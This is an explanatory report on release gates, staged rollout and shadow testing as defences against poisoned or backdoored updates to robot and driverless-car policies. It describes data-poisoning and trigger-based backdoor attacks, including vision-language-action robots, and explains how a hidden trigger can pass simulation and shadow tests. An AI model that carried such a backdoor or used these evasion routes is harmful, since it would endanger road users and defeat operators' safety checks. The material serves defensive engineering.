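# Testing, staged rollout and rollback as protection against corrupted updates to robot and vehicle fleets

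## How a robot or vehicle fleet is updated, and how an update can be corrupted

A robot or vehicle fleet is a group of machines that run the same software under one operator, such as driverless taxis in a city or robot arms packing boxes in several warehouses. The central part of that software is the policy, the learned model that turns sensor readings into actions such as braking, steering or closing a gripper. Operators retrain the policy repeatedly. The machines record what happens to them, engineers train a new version on some of those recordings, and every machine downloads it wirelessly (an over-the-air update). Training on one car's near miss can therefore improve every car in the fleet, but harmful behavior learned in training can spread just as widely.

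For that reason operators can place tests between training and general release. The newly trained policy is the candidate, and the one now running on the fleet is the incumbent. A release gate is any test or threshold that the candidate must pass before it reaches more machines. Gates include runs in simulation, a period in shadow mode (the candidate receives live sensor data, but the machine never executes its outputs) and a trial on a canary, a small group of machines that acts on the candidate's outputs before the rest of the fleet does. If trouble appears after release, a rollback returns the machines to an earlier version. All of these protections depend on bad behaviour appearing while someone is measuring, and a person who tampers with the training data has a strong incentive to prevent that.

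### From recorded experience to a new policy

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, outlines its update cycle in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), which calls it the outer learning loop. First, a model called the Critic flags poor driving in logs of driverless trips. Waymo then generates better alternative behaviours for the flagged events and uses them as training data. It runs the retrained driving software in a simulator, where the Critic checks that the fixes work. Waymo deploys the software after the company's safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". A later post, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds that feedback from riders and communities also helps to pick out events, and that automatic labelling software sorts the extracted data before retraining. The fleet drives millions of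 miles a week.

At that volume the choice of logs matters a great deal, because the Critic's criteria for an interesting event largely determine the next policy's training data. The same post warns of a driver "grading its own homework" and presents the Critic as the remedy. But Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from one foundation model, so a fault in data that reached this model could in principle affect the Critic as well as the driver. Waymo also runs a separate validation layer on the vehicle, which checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law.

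In robot manipulation, the cycle of collecting data and updating the robots can be much shorter. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained a single policy on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots across eight tasks, ranging from restocking shop shelves to brewing tea. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Each robot uploads complete attempts at a task, called episodes, including any stretch in which a human operator took over. A central learner mixes these with older data, updates the policy and sends it to all the robots every 50 training steps. In an eight-hour run, robots loaded each new policy a median of 38 seconds after it was published.

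In the algorithm that Wang and colleagues published, the step counter alone triggers a release, regardless of any test results. This is reasonable for an experiment with 16 robots and operators ready to intervene, but on thousands of unsupervised machines it would put a corrupted update (a released policy damaged by bad or manipulated training data) into use within about a minute of its publication. The system also retries uploads until each episode is stored, so it would deliver a harmful episode as reliably as a useful one. *SOP* (2026), which describes the infrastructure that this work builds on, likewise has every robot run the latest available policy as updates arrive.

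Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, applied the approach to 96 robots. Operators reset the workspace and marked each episode as a success or a failure. The policy learned to imitate the actions recorded in successful episodes, and the failures steered training towards similar moments in those episodes. One run on a phone-packaging task produced 9,834 episodes. In the final evaluation, two robots that had contributed no training data ran 120 trials on each of five tasks, with success rates between 93.3% and 99.2%.

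Testing on fresh hardware is sensible because it shows whether the policy has learned the task or only the quirks of particular machines. The success label is a limited filter because it records whether the phone ended up packed but does not rate the individual movements that the policy copies.

Some manipulation systems are updated in batches rather than in a continuous stream. In *A VLA That Learns From Experience*, Physical Intelligence (2025) used a method called RECAP to improve a policy with demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and corrections from remote operators. Wang and colleagues criticize such batch training as slow, since the policy cannot respond immediately to new conditions. But the pause between rounds is also the natural place for a release gate.

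### Three kinds of bad update

An update can go wrong without an attacker. One way is a regression, in which the new version does worse in a situation that an earlier version handled correctly. Retraining changes many of a network's weights at once, so a driving policy that gets better at roadworks may get worse at left turns across traffic. Engineers who keep a test for left turns have a good chance of noticing the regression.

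Broad corruption degrades ordinary behaviour generally, and its cause may be innocent, such as a batch of badly calibrated cameras, or deliberate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the deliberate kind availability poisoning. According to its guide to attacks on machine learning, monitoring standard performance metrics will usually reveal it because the drop in performance is large. One of the guide's examples is similar to the fleet's situation. Some industrial plants use software to detect cyberattacks, and engineers retrain it on data from normal operation as the plant's signals drift. An attacker who can imitate faulty sensor signals during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

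A targeted backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger may be an object, a phrase, a physical state or a whole scene. Researchers have tried quite different ones:

- *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) tested a trigger word on a real robot.
- *State Backdoor* (2026) used the starting position of a robot arm.
- *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movement of other traffic. In one of its tests, two vehicles passing at the same time were the trigger, and a sudden left turn was the planted response.

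Broad corruption and backdoors are mathematically similar. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where D is the honest data and Δ is the set of samples that the attacker has injected, altered or mislabelled. A budget ε limits the size of that set, so |Δ| ≤ ε. The attacker wants the trained model to make large errors, either across all the inputs it will meet (an availability attack) or on a chosen subset of them (a targeted attack). The attacker also has to keep D′ statistically close to D so that checks on the data do not reject it. For a backdoor, the chosen subset is the inputs that contain the trigger. If release tests include none of those inputs, the attack can leave the policy's test scores unchanged.

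Researchers report two numbers for a backdoored policy. Clean performance is how well the policy does when no trigger is present. Attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the attacker's chosen behaviour occurs. Suppose a robot arm completes 190 of 200 ordinary trials and then, with the trigger in view, makes the attacker's chosen movement in 45 of 50. Its clean performance is 95% and its attack success rate is 90%. A tester who doesn't know the trigger sees only the 95%, so if the policy already in use also scores 95%, the backdoored one looks like a normal replacement.

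The attack success rate in *State Backdoor* is meaningful only when compared with the arm's ordinary failure rate. The attack is untargeted, so any failure counts as a success, whatever movement the arm makes. An untampered arm that fails 5% of its ordinary trials would therefore have an attack success rate of 5%.

The traffic experiments also included scenes in which nearby vehicles drove paths that resembled the trigger without matching it. A backdoor that activates on these similar paths will activate more often in normal driving, so a release test has more chances to catch it.

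### What a signature proves

Operators can protect the download itself with a cryptographic signature. The developer's release system computes a digest of the policy file, a short value that in practice changes if even one bit of the file changes, and signs the digest with a private key. Each vehicle holds the matching public key. When the file arrives, the vehicle recomputes the digest and rejects the file if the signature does not match.

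The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which has published a standard format for signing models, says signing produces "a verifiable record of the origin and integrity" of a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) likewise treats signing as a basis for verifying where a model came from and whether it is authentic. Without this protection, someone who broke into the download channel could send vehicles any policy, and testing at headquarters would not help.

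A valid signature shows who issued an update and that nobody altered it in transit, but not what the model learned in training. If poisoned recordings went into training, the developer's system signs the resulting policy with the developer's key, and every vehicle accepts it because the signature is valid. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the supply chain for machine-learning models, therefore lists two separate dangers: an attacker may replace a model with something malicious, or a developer may train a model on poisoned data.

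Signing the recordings as well would only partly close the gap. A signed log from a fleet vehicle proves that the vehicle's cameras recorded the scene, but someone may have arranged that scene. NIST mentions protecting datasets with records of provenance and integrity, but only after the datasets have been cleaned.

### The assumed attacker

From here on, the attacker can influence what the fleet records but does not control the training code or the release process. The attacker could be a member of the public who interacts with the machines, an operator whose robot contributes episodes to the shared pool, or a supplier of demonstration data. The attacker may also be able to produce the trigger once the policy is in service, and can keep it hidden until then.

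The attackers in published experiments have roughly comparable powers, but the differences affect how far the results carry over. *!Imperio, smolVLA* considers a single malicious contributor to a shared dataset. The attacker in *State Backdoor* has access to the training data but does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training process. After release, that attacker must also be able to change the arm's starting position. The paper attributes this ability to staff with legitimate access, such as those who calibrate the joints. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra and colleagues (2025) used simple edits to the dataset, without access to the model's weights, to plant backdoors in policies that learn by copying demonstrations.

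*Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes an attack in which a supplier delivers recordings that look safe, and a policy trained directly on them is safe and effective. The harm appears when the customer uses the recordings to build a world model, a learned simulator that generates additional training data, and then trains a policy on that data. A customer who inspected the recordings, or even trained a trial policy on them, would find nothing wrong.

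An attacker who can edit a dataset has more control than one who can only influence what a fleet records, because recordings are selected and labelled before they enter the training set. In Waymo's loop, the Critic would first have to flag the scene the attacker had arranged. Waymo would then generate its own improved behaviour for that scene, so the attacker would not have chosen the action. Attackers have more direct influence over robots that imitate their own successful episodes or their operators' corrections, since a dishonest operator comes close to writing the training target. Results from edited datasets are therefore better evidence of what a policy can learn from bad data than of how easily an outsider could get that data into a particular company's pipeline.

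An attacker must also poison enough of the training data. The traffic experiments poisoned between 10% and 40% of it, which would be a large share for anyone to supply in a big fleet. However, that share is measured against the data selected for training, which may be far smaller than everything the fleet records.

### An illustrative fleet

Much of what follows depends on how many miles vehicles drive with a candidate update before the whole fleet receives it, and operators' release plans differ. An invented fleet of 4,000 vehicles, each driving 150 miles a day, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Together they drive 600,000 miles a day, or 4.2 million miles a week, the same general scale as the "millions" that Waymo reports.

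| Stage | Duration | Vehicles the candidate controls | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on the whole fleet | 14 days | 0 | 8.4 million |
| Release to 1% | 7 days | 40 | 42,000 |
| Release to 10% | 7 days | 400 | 420,000 |
| Release to everyone | from day 29 | 4,000 | 600,000 a day |

The plan takes four weeks, whereas one robot fleet loads a new policy in 38 seconds. Even so, the candidate has controlled vehicles for only 462,000 miles by the time it is released to the whole fleet, which covers more than that in a day. Shadow mode adds about 18 times as many miles, but the incumbent controls the vehicles throughout.

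## Simulation regression suites

A candidate must normally pass tests in simulation before the four-week plan above begins. Simulation lets engineers try it in thousands of emergencies at little expense and without injuring anyone. They do much of this testing with a regression suite, a fixed set of scenarios that they run on every candidate to compare its results with the incumbent's in each scenario.

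Exploratory testing, by contrast, is a good way to find failures that nobody had thought of. A search program varies speeds, positions and weather, and focuses on the conditions that cause the software trouble. But each version of the software then faces different scenarios, so a rise in failures may mean that the policy is worse or only that the search happened to find harder scenarios. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, give this as a reason for keeping Waymo's own scenario set finite.

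Benchmark scoring also uses fixed scenarios, but it combines the results into one number for ranking systems. If the current version passes 910 of 1,000 scenarios and a candidate fixes 30 but breaks 28, the candidate passes 912 and scores slightly higher. Engineers running a regression suite need to see the 28 scenarios that the candidate broke.

### Building a suite

Crash records are the obvious first source of test scenarios, since human drivers will keep running red lights around automated vehicles. Police reports rarely describe the last seconds before impact, so engineers add video from instrumented cars and dashcams, which supplies realistic speeds and accelerations. Field logs add situations that were difficult for the fleet, such as those in which a safety driver took over. Engineers also design hazards from scratch by listing combinations of road layout, road user and manoeuvre,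 removing those that could never produce a conflict, and writing scenarios for the rest.

The simplest way to run a recorded scenario is to replay the log. The candidate receives the old sensor data, and engineers compare its chosen actions with those of the vehicle that made the recording. This is an open-loop test, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the candidate does. If the original vehicle crashed and the candidate brakes a second earlier, the next frame still shows the road from the original vehicle's position, so the test can't show whether braking earlier would have avoided the crash.

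In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the vehicle according to each action and produces sensor data for the new position. A slight drift can then grow into a collision, as it could on the road. The simulated sensor data and the other road users must be realistic, or the test results will reflect the simulator's faults.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes evaluating a system in two stages. Testers first apply prescriptive rules, and a single breach ends the evaluation. If the system breaks none of them, testers then assess risk by comparing the likelihood and severity of its failures with a tolerable level.

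A release gate can compare the candidate with the incumbent, an outside standard, or both. Comparing only with the incumbent permits slow decline, since ten releases that each lose a little can all pass. If the gate uses only an outside standard, a candidate can be much worse than the incumbent and still pass, as long as the incumbent was well above the standard. Using both adds almost no work, because the same simulations serve both comparisons.

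Simulators are also noisy. Software modules that run in parallel may exchange messages in a slightly different order each time, so the same policy can avoid a pedestrian on one run and hit her on the next. Engineers therefore run unchanged software several times, measure the spread, and set the blocking threshold above it. They can also rerun any scenario that switches from pass to fail, because a real fault will usually recur.

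### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

The suite that Kusano and colleagues describe covers emergencies that other road users cause, such as a driver running a red light. It excludes sensor failures, which Waymo examines by other methods. To prepare for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo reused relevant scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and searched its driving data for situations that denser streets would add. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so engineers staged a pedestrian emerging from a crowd into the vehicle's path. In another new scenario, someone jumped from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The finished set contained more than 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist.

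Most scenarios begin on a closed test track. Crews act out the conflict at safe distances, using mannequins where a person would be at risk, and Waymo turns the recorded sensor data into a simulation. It can then change the other actors' speeds or positions to make a collision more likely. Waymo generates synthetic sensor data for scenes that are too dangerous or impractical to stage. The simulator runs the vehicle's own perception, prediction and planning software, and sets each module's delay to the 95th percentile of its running time on the road. Without that delay, a candidate version could perform well only because it reacted faster in simulation than it would in the car.

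Waymo compares the results with a simulated human driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". NIEON is never drunk or distracted, and its reaction times come from data on attentive people. The standard is demanding in one respect, because the model simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps the best outcome, whereas a person has to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON, as the responding driver, reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo gives NIEON quicker reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which makes the comparison stricter for the candidate.

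Two counts decide the result. The first is collisions, meaning any contact except impacts confined to the rear of the Waymo vehicle or those that occur while it is stationary. The second is serious-injury events. An injury model estimates the probability that someone suffers an injury of level 3 or worse on a standard medical scale, and Waymo counts an event when that probability reaches:

- 5% in a collision between vehicles
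- 1.5% for a child on foot
- 10% for any other pedestrian, a cyclist or a motorcyclist

The candidate must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts in each of 35 safety groups, which are families of similar conflicts. It must also do so across all vehicle scenarios combined and across all scenarios with pedestrians or cyclists combined. Good results with cars therefore can't make up for bad results with cyclists. Waymo doesn't weight scenarios by how often they happen, so the score measures competence and doesn't predict a crash rate.

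The scenarios also have to be hard enough to separate good drivers from mediocre ones. Waymo varies NIEON's reaction time, checks whether the collision rate in each group changes significantly, and collects more scenarios where it doesn't. It sees no need for extra scenes where NIEON would easily avoid a collision, because it relies on other methods to find novel failures there. That makes sense for measuring emergency skill, but a planted response such as a sudden left turn would cause a crash in an otherwise easy scene, and Waymo has little reason to include many of those in this suite.

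To measure noise, Waymo ran the evaluation about ten times on the same software. In 95% of cases, a group's score changed by no more than 1.5% of the group's scenarios for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so its collision count can change by five or six by chance. A regression that affects only two or three scenarios is therefore too small to distinguish from noise in the group score.

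Waymo also checks the simulator by running about 70 of the scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that its errors tend to overstate the risk. It is harder to check whether the suite covers enough situations. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 simulated collisions, each starting from a moment when a test driver had taken over. Of these, 106 (25%) matched no scenario in the suite, so Waymo added scenarios for them. However, the review could only reveal gaps that test drivers had already encountered, and a fault in how the cars drove around school buses still reached Waymo's fleet in 2025.

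In one regression in the paper, a candidate had more simulated collisions with pedestrians crossing in front of the vehicle than its predecessor did. Engineers found that the old version had braked lightly and passed close by, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Relative to NIEON, the increase was one collision. Waymo made no change because the group still met the criterion and the new behaviour was more cautious. The decision looks sensible, but it required judgement and an understanding of why collisions had increased.

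### The twelve acceptance criteria

Collision avoidance is one of twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before approving a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types as occasions for a review. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) explains what each criterion covers.

| Criterion | What reviewers assess |
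|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| 2. Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how severe its consequences would be |
| 3. Verification and validation | Whether each written requirement passes its tests |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | Emergencies caused by others, compared with a reference driver |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with humans and earlier releases |
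| 6. Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in set scenarios and in estimated road use |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios that could injure badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Known bugs, each judged by its worst plausible outcome |
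| 11. Risk management | Differences between intended and expected behaviour, tracked until resolved |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring in service, with the option of suspending it |

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell how much braking performance a candidate could lose before Waymo stopped it. The owner of each method writes a report, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion formally outranks the others, but a single event can block a release, and Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

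The fifth criterion protects most directly against corrupted updates because it checks for regressions against earlier releases in both real and simulated collisions. The ninth also helps because reviewers could infer from a steady supply of new dangerous scenarios that their suite is incomplete. The cybersecurity criterion may help less than its name suggests because Favarò and colleagues assign it only to the architectural layer, which includes the base vehicle, the sensors and the computers. Poisoned recordings would change how the vehicle drives, which the behavioural criteria cover.

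### From one failure to a family of tests

Adding only the scene of a known failure to the suite gives weak protection, because retraining may teach the policy to pass that scene while the same fault remains at another speed or in the rain. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning one failure into several related tests.

The method starts from a failure found by DriveFuzz, a program that mutates driving scenarios until the driving software breaks a rule. A language model reads the scenario and execution records and proposes a cause, such as the software failing to slow down when another vehicle partly blocks the route. The model then suggests changes to traffic, route, puddles or weather that should leave this cause intact. Deterministic code converts the suggestions into scenario files, because a language model writing the files itself may well place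 a car off the road. The simulator runs each file with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and human reviewers use videos and traces to decide whether the original cause is still present.

DriveFuzz produced 169 failures in 1,000 runs. Cao and colleagues picked 30 of them and had six language models each write two guided variants of every failure, 360 in total. They compared 180 of these, one per failure and model, with 180 unguided variants that the same models wrote from only a summary of the scene and the type of failure. Reviewers confirmed the original cause in 65 of the guided variants and 53 of the unguided ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the counts were 99 and 80 (p = 0.011). The guidance probably helps modestly.

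Of the 180 guided variants, 94 triggered some failure, but reviewers confirmed the right failure in only 65. In one case, an unguided variant of a collision produced a red-light violation instead. Engineers who accepted every failing variant would add many tests for other bugs to the suite. Nine of the 30 failures had no confirmed variant at first, and four more rounds of feedback recovered three of them, all in the first two rounds. All nine involved more than one kind of violation, which may have made the cause harder to isolate. The method also needs a failure to start from, so it can't produce tests for a backdoor whose trigger has never appeared.

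### Judging robot arms in simulators and world models

Tests on real robot arms are slow because someone has to reset the scene, watch for danger and judge the outcome. *X2Real* (2026) therefore recommends simulation as a supplement. It also argues that total success on a few fixed tasks is a poor measure of a general-purpose policy, which has to cope with new objects, rooms and instructions.

A conventional simulator computes movement and contact from physics. A learned world model predicts the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action, so a policy can act inside generated video. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) measures how well such a model judges policies by the correlation

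ρ = Corr(S_real(π), S_wm(π)),

where S_real(π) is the success rate of policy π on real robots and S_wm(π) is its success rate in the world model. The correlation is close to 1 when policies that do better in reality also do better in the model.

*RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies in closed loop, starting from images in RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on one type of graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies over 90 matched real sessions each. Its world model generated video from each policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policies never reacted to the generated images. GPT-5 then judged success from the video. *WorldComposer* (2026) instead tested four policies in detailed simulated copies of real settings.

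Other work compares world models with conventional simulators, which does not directly measure how well the world models match reality. *PrimeSim* (2026) made this comparison for eight policies, and *RoboScape* (2025) made it for successive checkpoints (saved versions) of a single policy. *DreamTrue* (2026) used 240 action sequences from four policies.

| Work | Success rates compared with | Measured agreement |
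|---|---|---|
| *RoboWorld* | Real robots | Pearson r = 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots | r = 0.983 |
| *WorldComposer* | Real robots | r = 0.91 |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator | r = 0.99, mean gap 2.8 points |
| *RoboScape* | Simulator | r = 0.953 |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | Rank correlation 0.937, mean error 7.1 points |

These high correlations are not enough for a release gate, because a world model that added ten points to every policy's success rate would still have a correlation of exactly 1. *PrimeSim* reports that an older world model reached r = 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18.3 points. A gate with a fixed pass mark might have rejected all three.

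Overrating a policy is more dangerous than underrating it. *DreamTrue* found that baseline world models tended to show the task as completed after a failed grasp. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, although that comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task. Simulated scores were also slightly too high in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026).

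The policies in these comparisons also tend to differ a lot. In *PrimeSim* their success rates ran from 29.3% to 85.0%, and ranking policies that far apart is much easier than distinguishing a candidate from an incumbent that shares most of its training. Comparing checkpoints of the same policy is closer to a release decision, and both *RoboScape* and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* included such checkpoints. The world model may also be unsafe to rely on if its training recordings were poisoned.

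### How many trials are enough

Engineers have to decide when to stop running trials, whether real or simulated. If they run a significance test after every trial and stop as soon as it shows a difference, they are more likely to get a false positive, because each extra test is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) applied a standard test this way in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, its false-positive rate rose above the 5% it was supposed to guarantee.

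Their alternative, STEP, lets engineers check the results repeatedly during testing. Let p₀ be the incumbent's true success rate and p₁ the candidate's. The starting assumption is that the candidate is no better (p₁ ≤ p₀). After n trials of each policy, the decision to stop or run another trial depends on n and the two success counts. An optimisation program works out this rule before testing begins. It spreads the permitted risk of a false result, α, evenly over the maximum number of trials, N, so that each step adds at most α/N and the total never exceeds α. Running the test in both directions lets engineers detect a worse candidate as well as a better one.

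STEP needs few trials to detect large differences between policies. On a towel-folding task, where a later checkpoint succeeded in 92% of trials and an earlier one in 56%, it needed 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum set in advance. In simulations, it used up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Small differences take many more trials to detect. Two policies that put a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, which was not enough for STEP to establish which was better. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a confident answer would require setting the maximum at about 500 trials per policy.

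A release gate has to pass or block a candidate even when the test result is "undecided". If it blocks only candidates that are provably worse, a candidate that has lost eight points may well pass after 100 trials. It is safer to require evidence that any loss is smaller than an agreed margin, though a narrow margin can require thousands of trials. The guarantee also assumes that every trial draws its starting conditions independently from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover objects or scenes outside that distribution.

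### Three faults in one suite

Suppose the 4,000-vehicle fleet has a suite the size of Waymo's, with 370 scenarios in a typical safety group. In one group, the incumbent collides 40 times and the reference driver 60 times. The count varies by five or six by chance.

First, bad training data makes the candidate brake half a second late. At 30 miles an hour, the vehicle travels nearly seven metres further before slowing, and the candidate collides 90 times. It does worse than both the incumbent and the reference driver, and other groups show the same pattern. The suite catches this fault easily and would still do so with a rather different choice of scenarios.

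Next, suppose the candidate brakes normally except when a cyclist swerves around an opening car door, which the suite tests in 12 variations. If all 12 now end in a collision, the count rises to 52. The increase is well beyond chance, but 52 is still better than the reference driver's 60, so only comparison with the incumbent reveals the problem. With three variations instead of 12, the total of 43 would look like noise, and engineers would have to notice the individual scenarios that changed and rerun them. The suite contains the evidence in both cases, but a gate based only on group totals may miss it.

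In the last case, the candidate fails to brake for a van with a striped orange kayak on its roof. The simulator has vans but no such kayak, so the candidate's results match the incumbent's on every test and the suite passes it.

Adding scenarios helps only if the simulator includes the object that exposes the fault. If each independent scenario has a probability q of containing the object and exposing the fault, the probability that at least one of n scenarios will expose it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in a thousand, 3,000 scenarios would expose the fault about 95% of the time. If the simulator has no kayak, q is zero, and no number of scenarios will expose the fault. Copying scenarios or changing the weather, the speeds or the position of the van doesn't help, because every new scene still uses the same stock of objects.

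Waymo does not test every appearance of every object because, by Kusano and colleagues' estimate, doing so could make the suite hundreds to thousands of times larger. The company relies instead on separate perception tests for confidence that the vehicle performs equally well across variations of the same object. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary faults, but a backdoor can break it, because the policy may correctly recognise two vans that look different and still brake for only one.

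World models can have the same gap. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* took its test scenes from the simulator's own training distribution, so an object missing from that distribution would also be missing from the tests.

The recordings used for retraining are a better place to look for the trigger. An attacker who works through the fleet's cameras has to place the trigger, in this case the kayak, in view of one of them, so a closed-loop test built from those recordings could include it. Engineers would still have to select the right recording, and the simulator would have to preserve the kayak's appearance. Otherwise, testers would have to add unusual objects to the simulations deliberately.

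## Shadow mode: running the new policy without letting it act

Shadow mode tests the new policy on real streets, where it may meet objects that the simulator lacks, such as a van carrying a kayak. The new policy's outputs go to a log and never reach the steering or brakes, and the current policy or a human driver stays in control.

*Shadow tests*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a similar method for online services. A new model receives a copy of each live request, but only the current model's answer goes back to the caller. The operator can log the new model's answers for comparison or discard them. AWS recommends shadow tests for finding configuration errors and performance problems such as slow responses. Shadow mode helps find the same problems in vehicle fleets, where a new model may run more slowly on a car's hardware than it did at headquarters. Most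 of the difficulties with shadow mode on the road arise because each steering command changes what the cameras see next, whereas a web request rarely depends on how the service answered the last one.

Three other practices also compare an old version with a new one:

| Practice | What the candidate receives | What controls the machine | What engineers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recordings that engineers selected earlier | Nothing, since the trip is over | The candidate's plans in chosen scenes |
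| Shadow mode | Live data from ordinary trips | The incumbent or a human | Its plans in whatever the fleet meets, and its computing delays |
| Canary deployment | Live data on a few machines | The candidate | Real outcomes on a small scale |
| A/B testing | Live data in one of two comparable groups | The candidate in one group, the incumbent in the other | The difference in real outcomes |

Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, place shadow mode after replay and simulation and before the canary stage.

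### Comparing with a driver or with the incumbent

Tesla announced its version of shadow mode in October 2016, for cars that customers would be driving themselves. According to Teslarati, a trade news site, the cars would log when Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and Tesla would compare these records with what actually happened. Ubergizmo's *tesla autopilot mode runs in shadow mode* (2016) described the aim as finding false positives and false negatives. After a crash, for example, the data could indicate whether Autopilot would have avoided it.

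In a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in February 2018, Tesla wrote that features in shadow mode "run in the background without actuating vehicle controls". The company used the data to compare these features with human drivers and with the existing Autopilot. Tesla also cited billions of miles, but that figure refers to driving data from customers' cars in general, so the amount of shadow testing may have been much smaller.

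Comparing the candidate with a human driver provides an outside standard, but people speed, drift in their lanes and choose different routes, so many disagreements have nothing to do with a fault in the candidate. Comparing it with the incumbent should produce fewer disagreements, and those that remain point to whatever retraining changed. This comparison is better for finding regressions, although it can't reveal a fault that both versions share. The operator of a driverless taxi can usually compare the candidate only with the incumbent.

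Bhattacharjee and Shi also recommend running a new end-to-end driving model in shadow mode against the old one, then judging it on safety events, rule compliance, computing delay and power use. They list shadow mode among the stages that modern operators use. Their paper is an academic overview, so it is better evidence of accepted practice than of what any particular company does.

### How a disagreement reaches a reviewer

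A simple version works like this. Several times a second, the vehicle gives both policies the same sensor data. Each policy returns a plan, a list of the positions that the vehicle should occupy over the next few seconds. Software on the vehicle then calculates the average distance between the two plans:

d = (1/K) Σₖ ‖x_C(k) − x_I(k)‖

Here x_C(k) and x_I(k) are the positions that the candidate and the incumbent plan for moment k, and K is the number of moments compared. If d exceeds a threshold τ, the vehicle saves the sensor data from the seconds around that point and uploads it. Software at headquarters sorts the clips, and people review some or all of them.

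Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a stopped van. The incumbent plans to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and the candidate plans to keep its speed. Their planned positions are 2 metres apart after one second, 8 after two and 18 after three, so d is about 9.3 metres. If both versions instead plan to pull away from a green light at 2 metres per second squared, but the candidate starts half a second later, d is only 1.75 metres over the same three seconds. A threshold of 3 metres would flag the missed braking but not the slow start.

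But a small difference can be dangerous. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, studied 269 turns in simulators built from recordings of real driving. They took turns that a model had failed and rotated each of its plans to correct the car's heading error. In one of the simulators the median correction was 0.7°, which moves a point ten metres ahead by about 12 centimetres. With these corrections, the driving model garage completed 7 of 10 turns it had failed, but it completed none when the plans were rotated by the same angles in random directions. The sample is small, but a threshold of 3 metres would ignore differences many times larger than these. Engineers can partly compensate by weighting the distance, so that half a metre towards a cyclist counts for more than half a metre on an empty road.

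The incumbent also influences the candidate's input. Driving policies often receive the vehicle's speed and recent motion, and in shadow mode the incumbent determines both. Once the incumbent brakes, the candidate's input shows the car slowing, and the candidate may plan to keep slowing for that reason alone. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used driving benchmark, cites a "blind" network that used only the vehicle's own motion and matched the best results on an older dataset, where about 75% of the scenes were simple straight driving. Comparing the two policies is therefore most informative just before the incumbent reacts.

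Easy driving also inflates the overall agreement rate. On unfiltered data, *NAVSIM* found that holding speed and direction constant scored 79%, against 91% for human driving. Once easy scenes and scenes with labelling errors were removed, the same rule scored 22% and human driving 95%. Since most of a fleet's miles are easy, a candidate could agree with the incumbent 99.9% of the time and still be dangerous in the remaining 0.1%.

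### The missing future

Suppose a plastic bag blows across the road. The candidate policy would have braked hard, but the incumbent drives on and the bag drifts away. The recording can't show whether the lorry behind would have stopped in time if the car had braked.

Shadow mode uses live data, but it is still an open-loop test, with the same limit as log replay. The candidate policy never starts from the result of its own previous plan, so a slight steering bias may look harmless each time.

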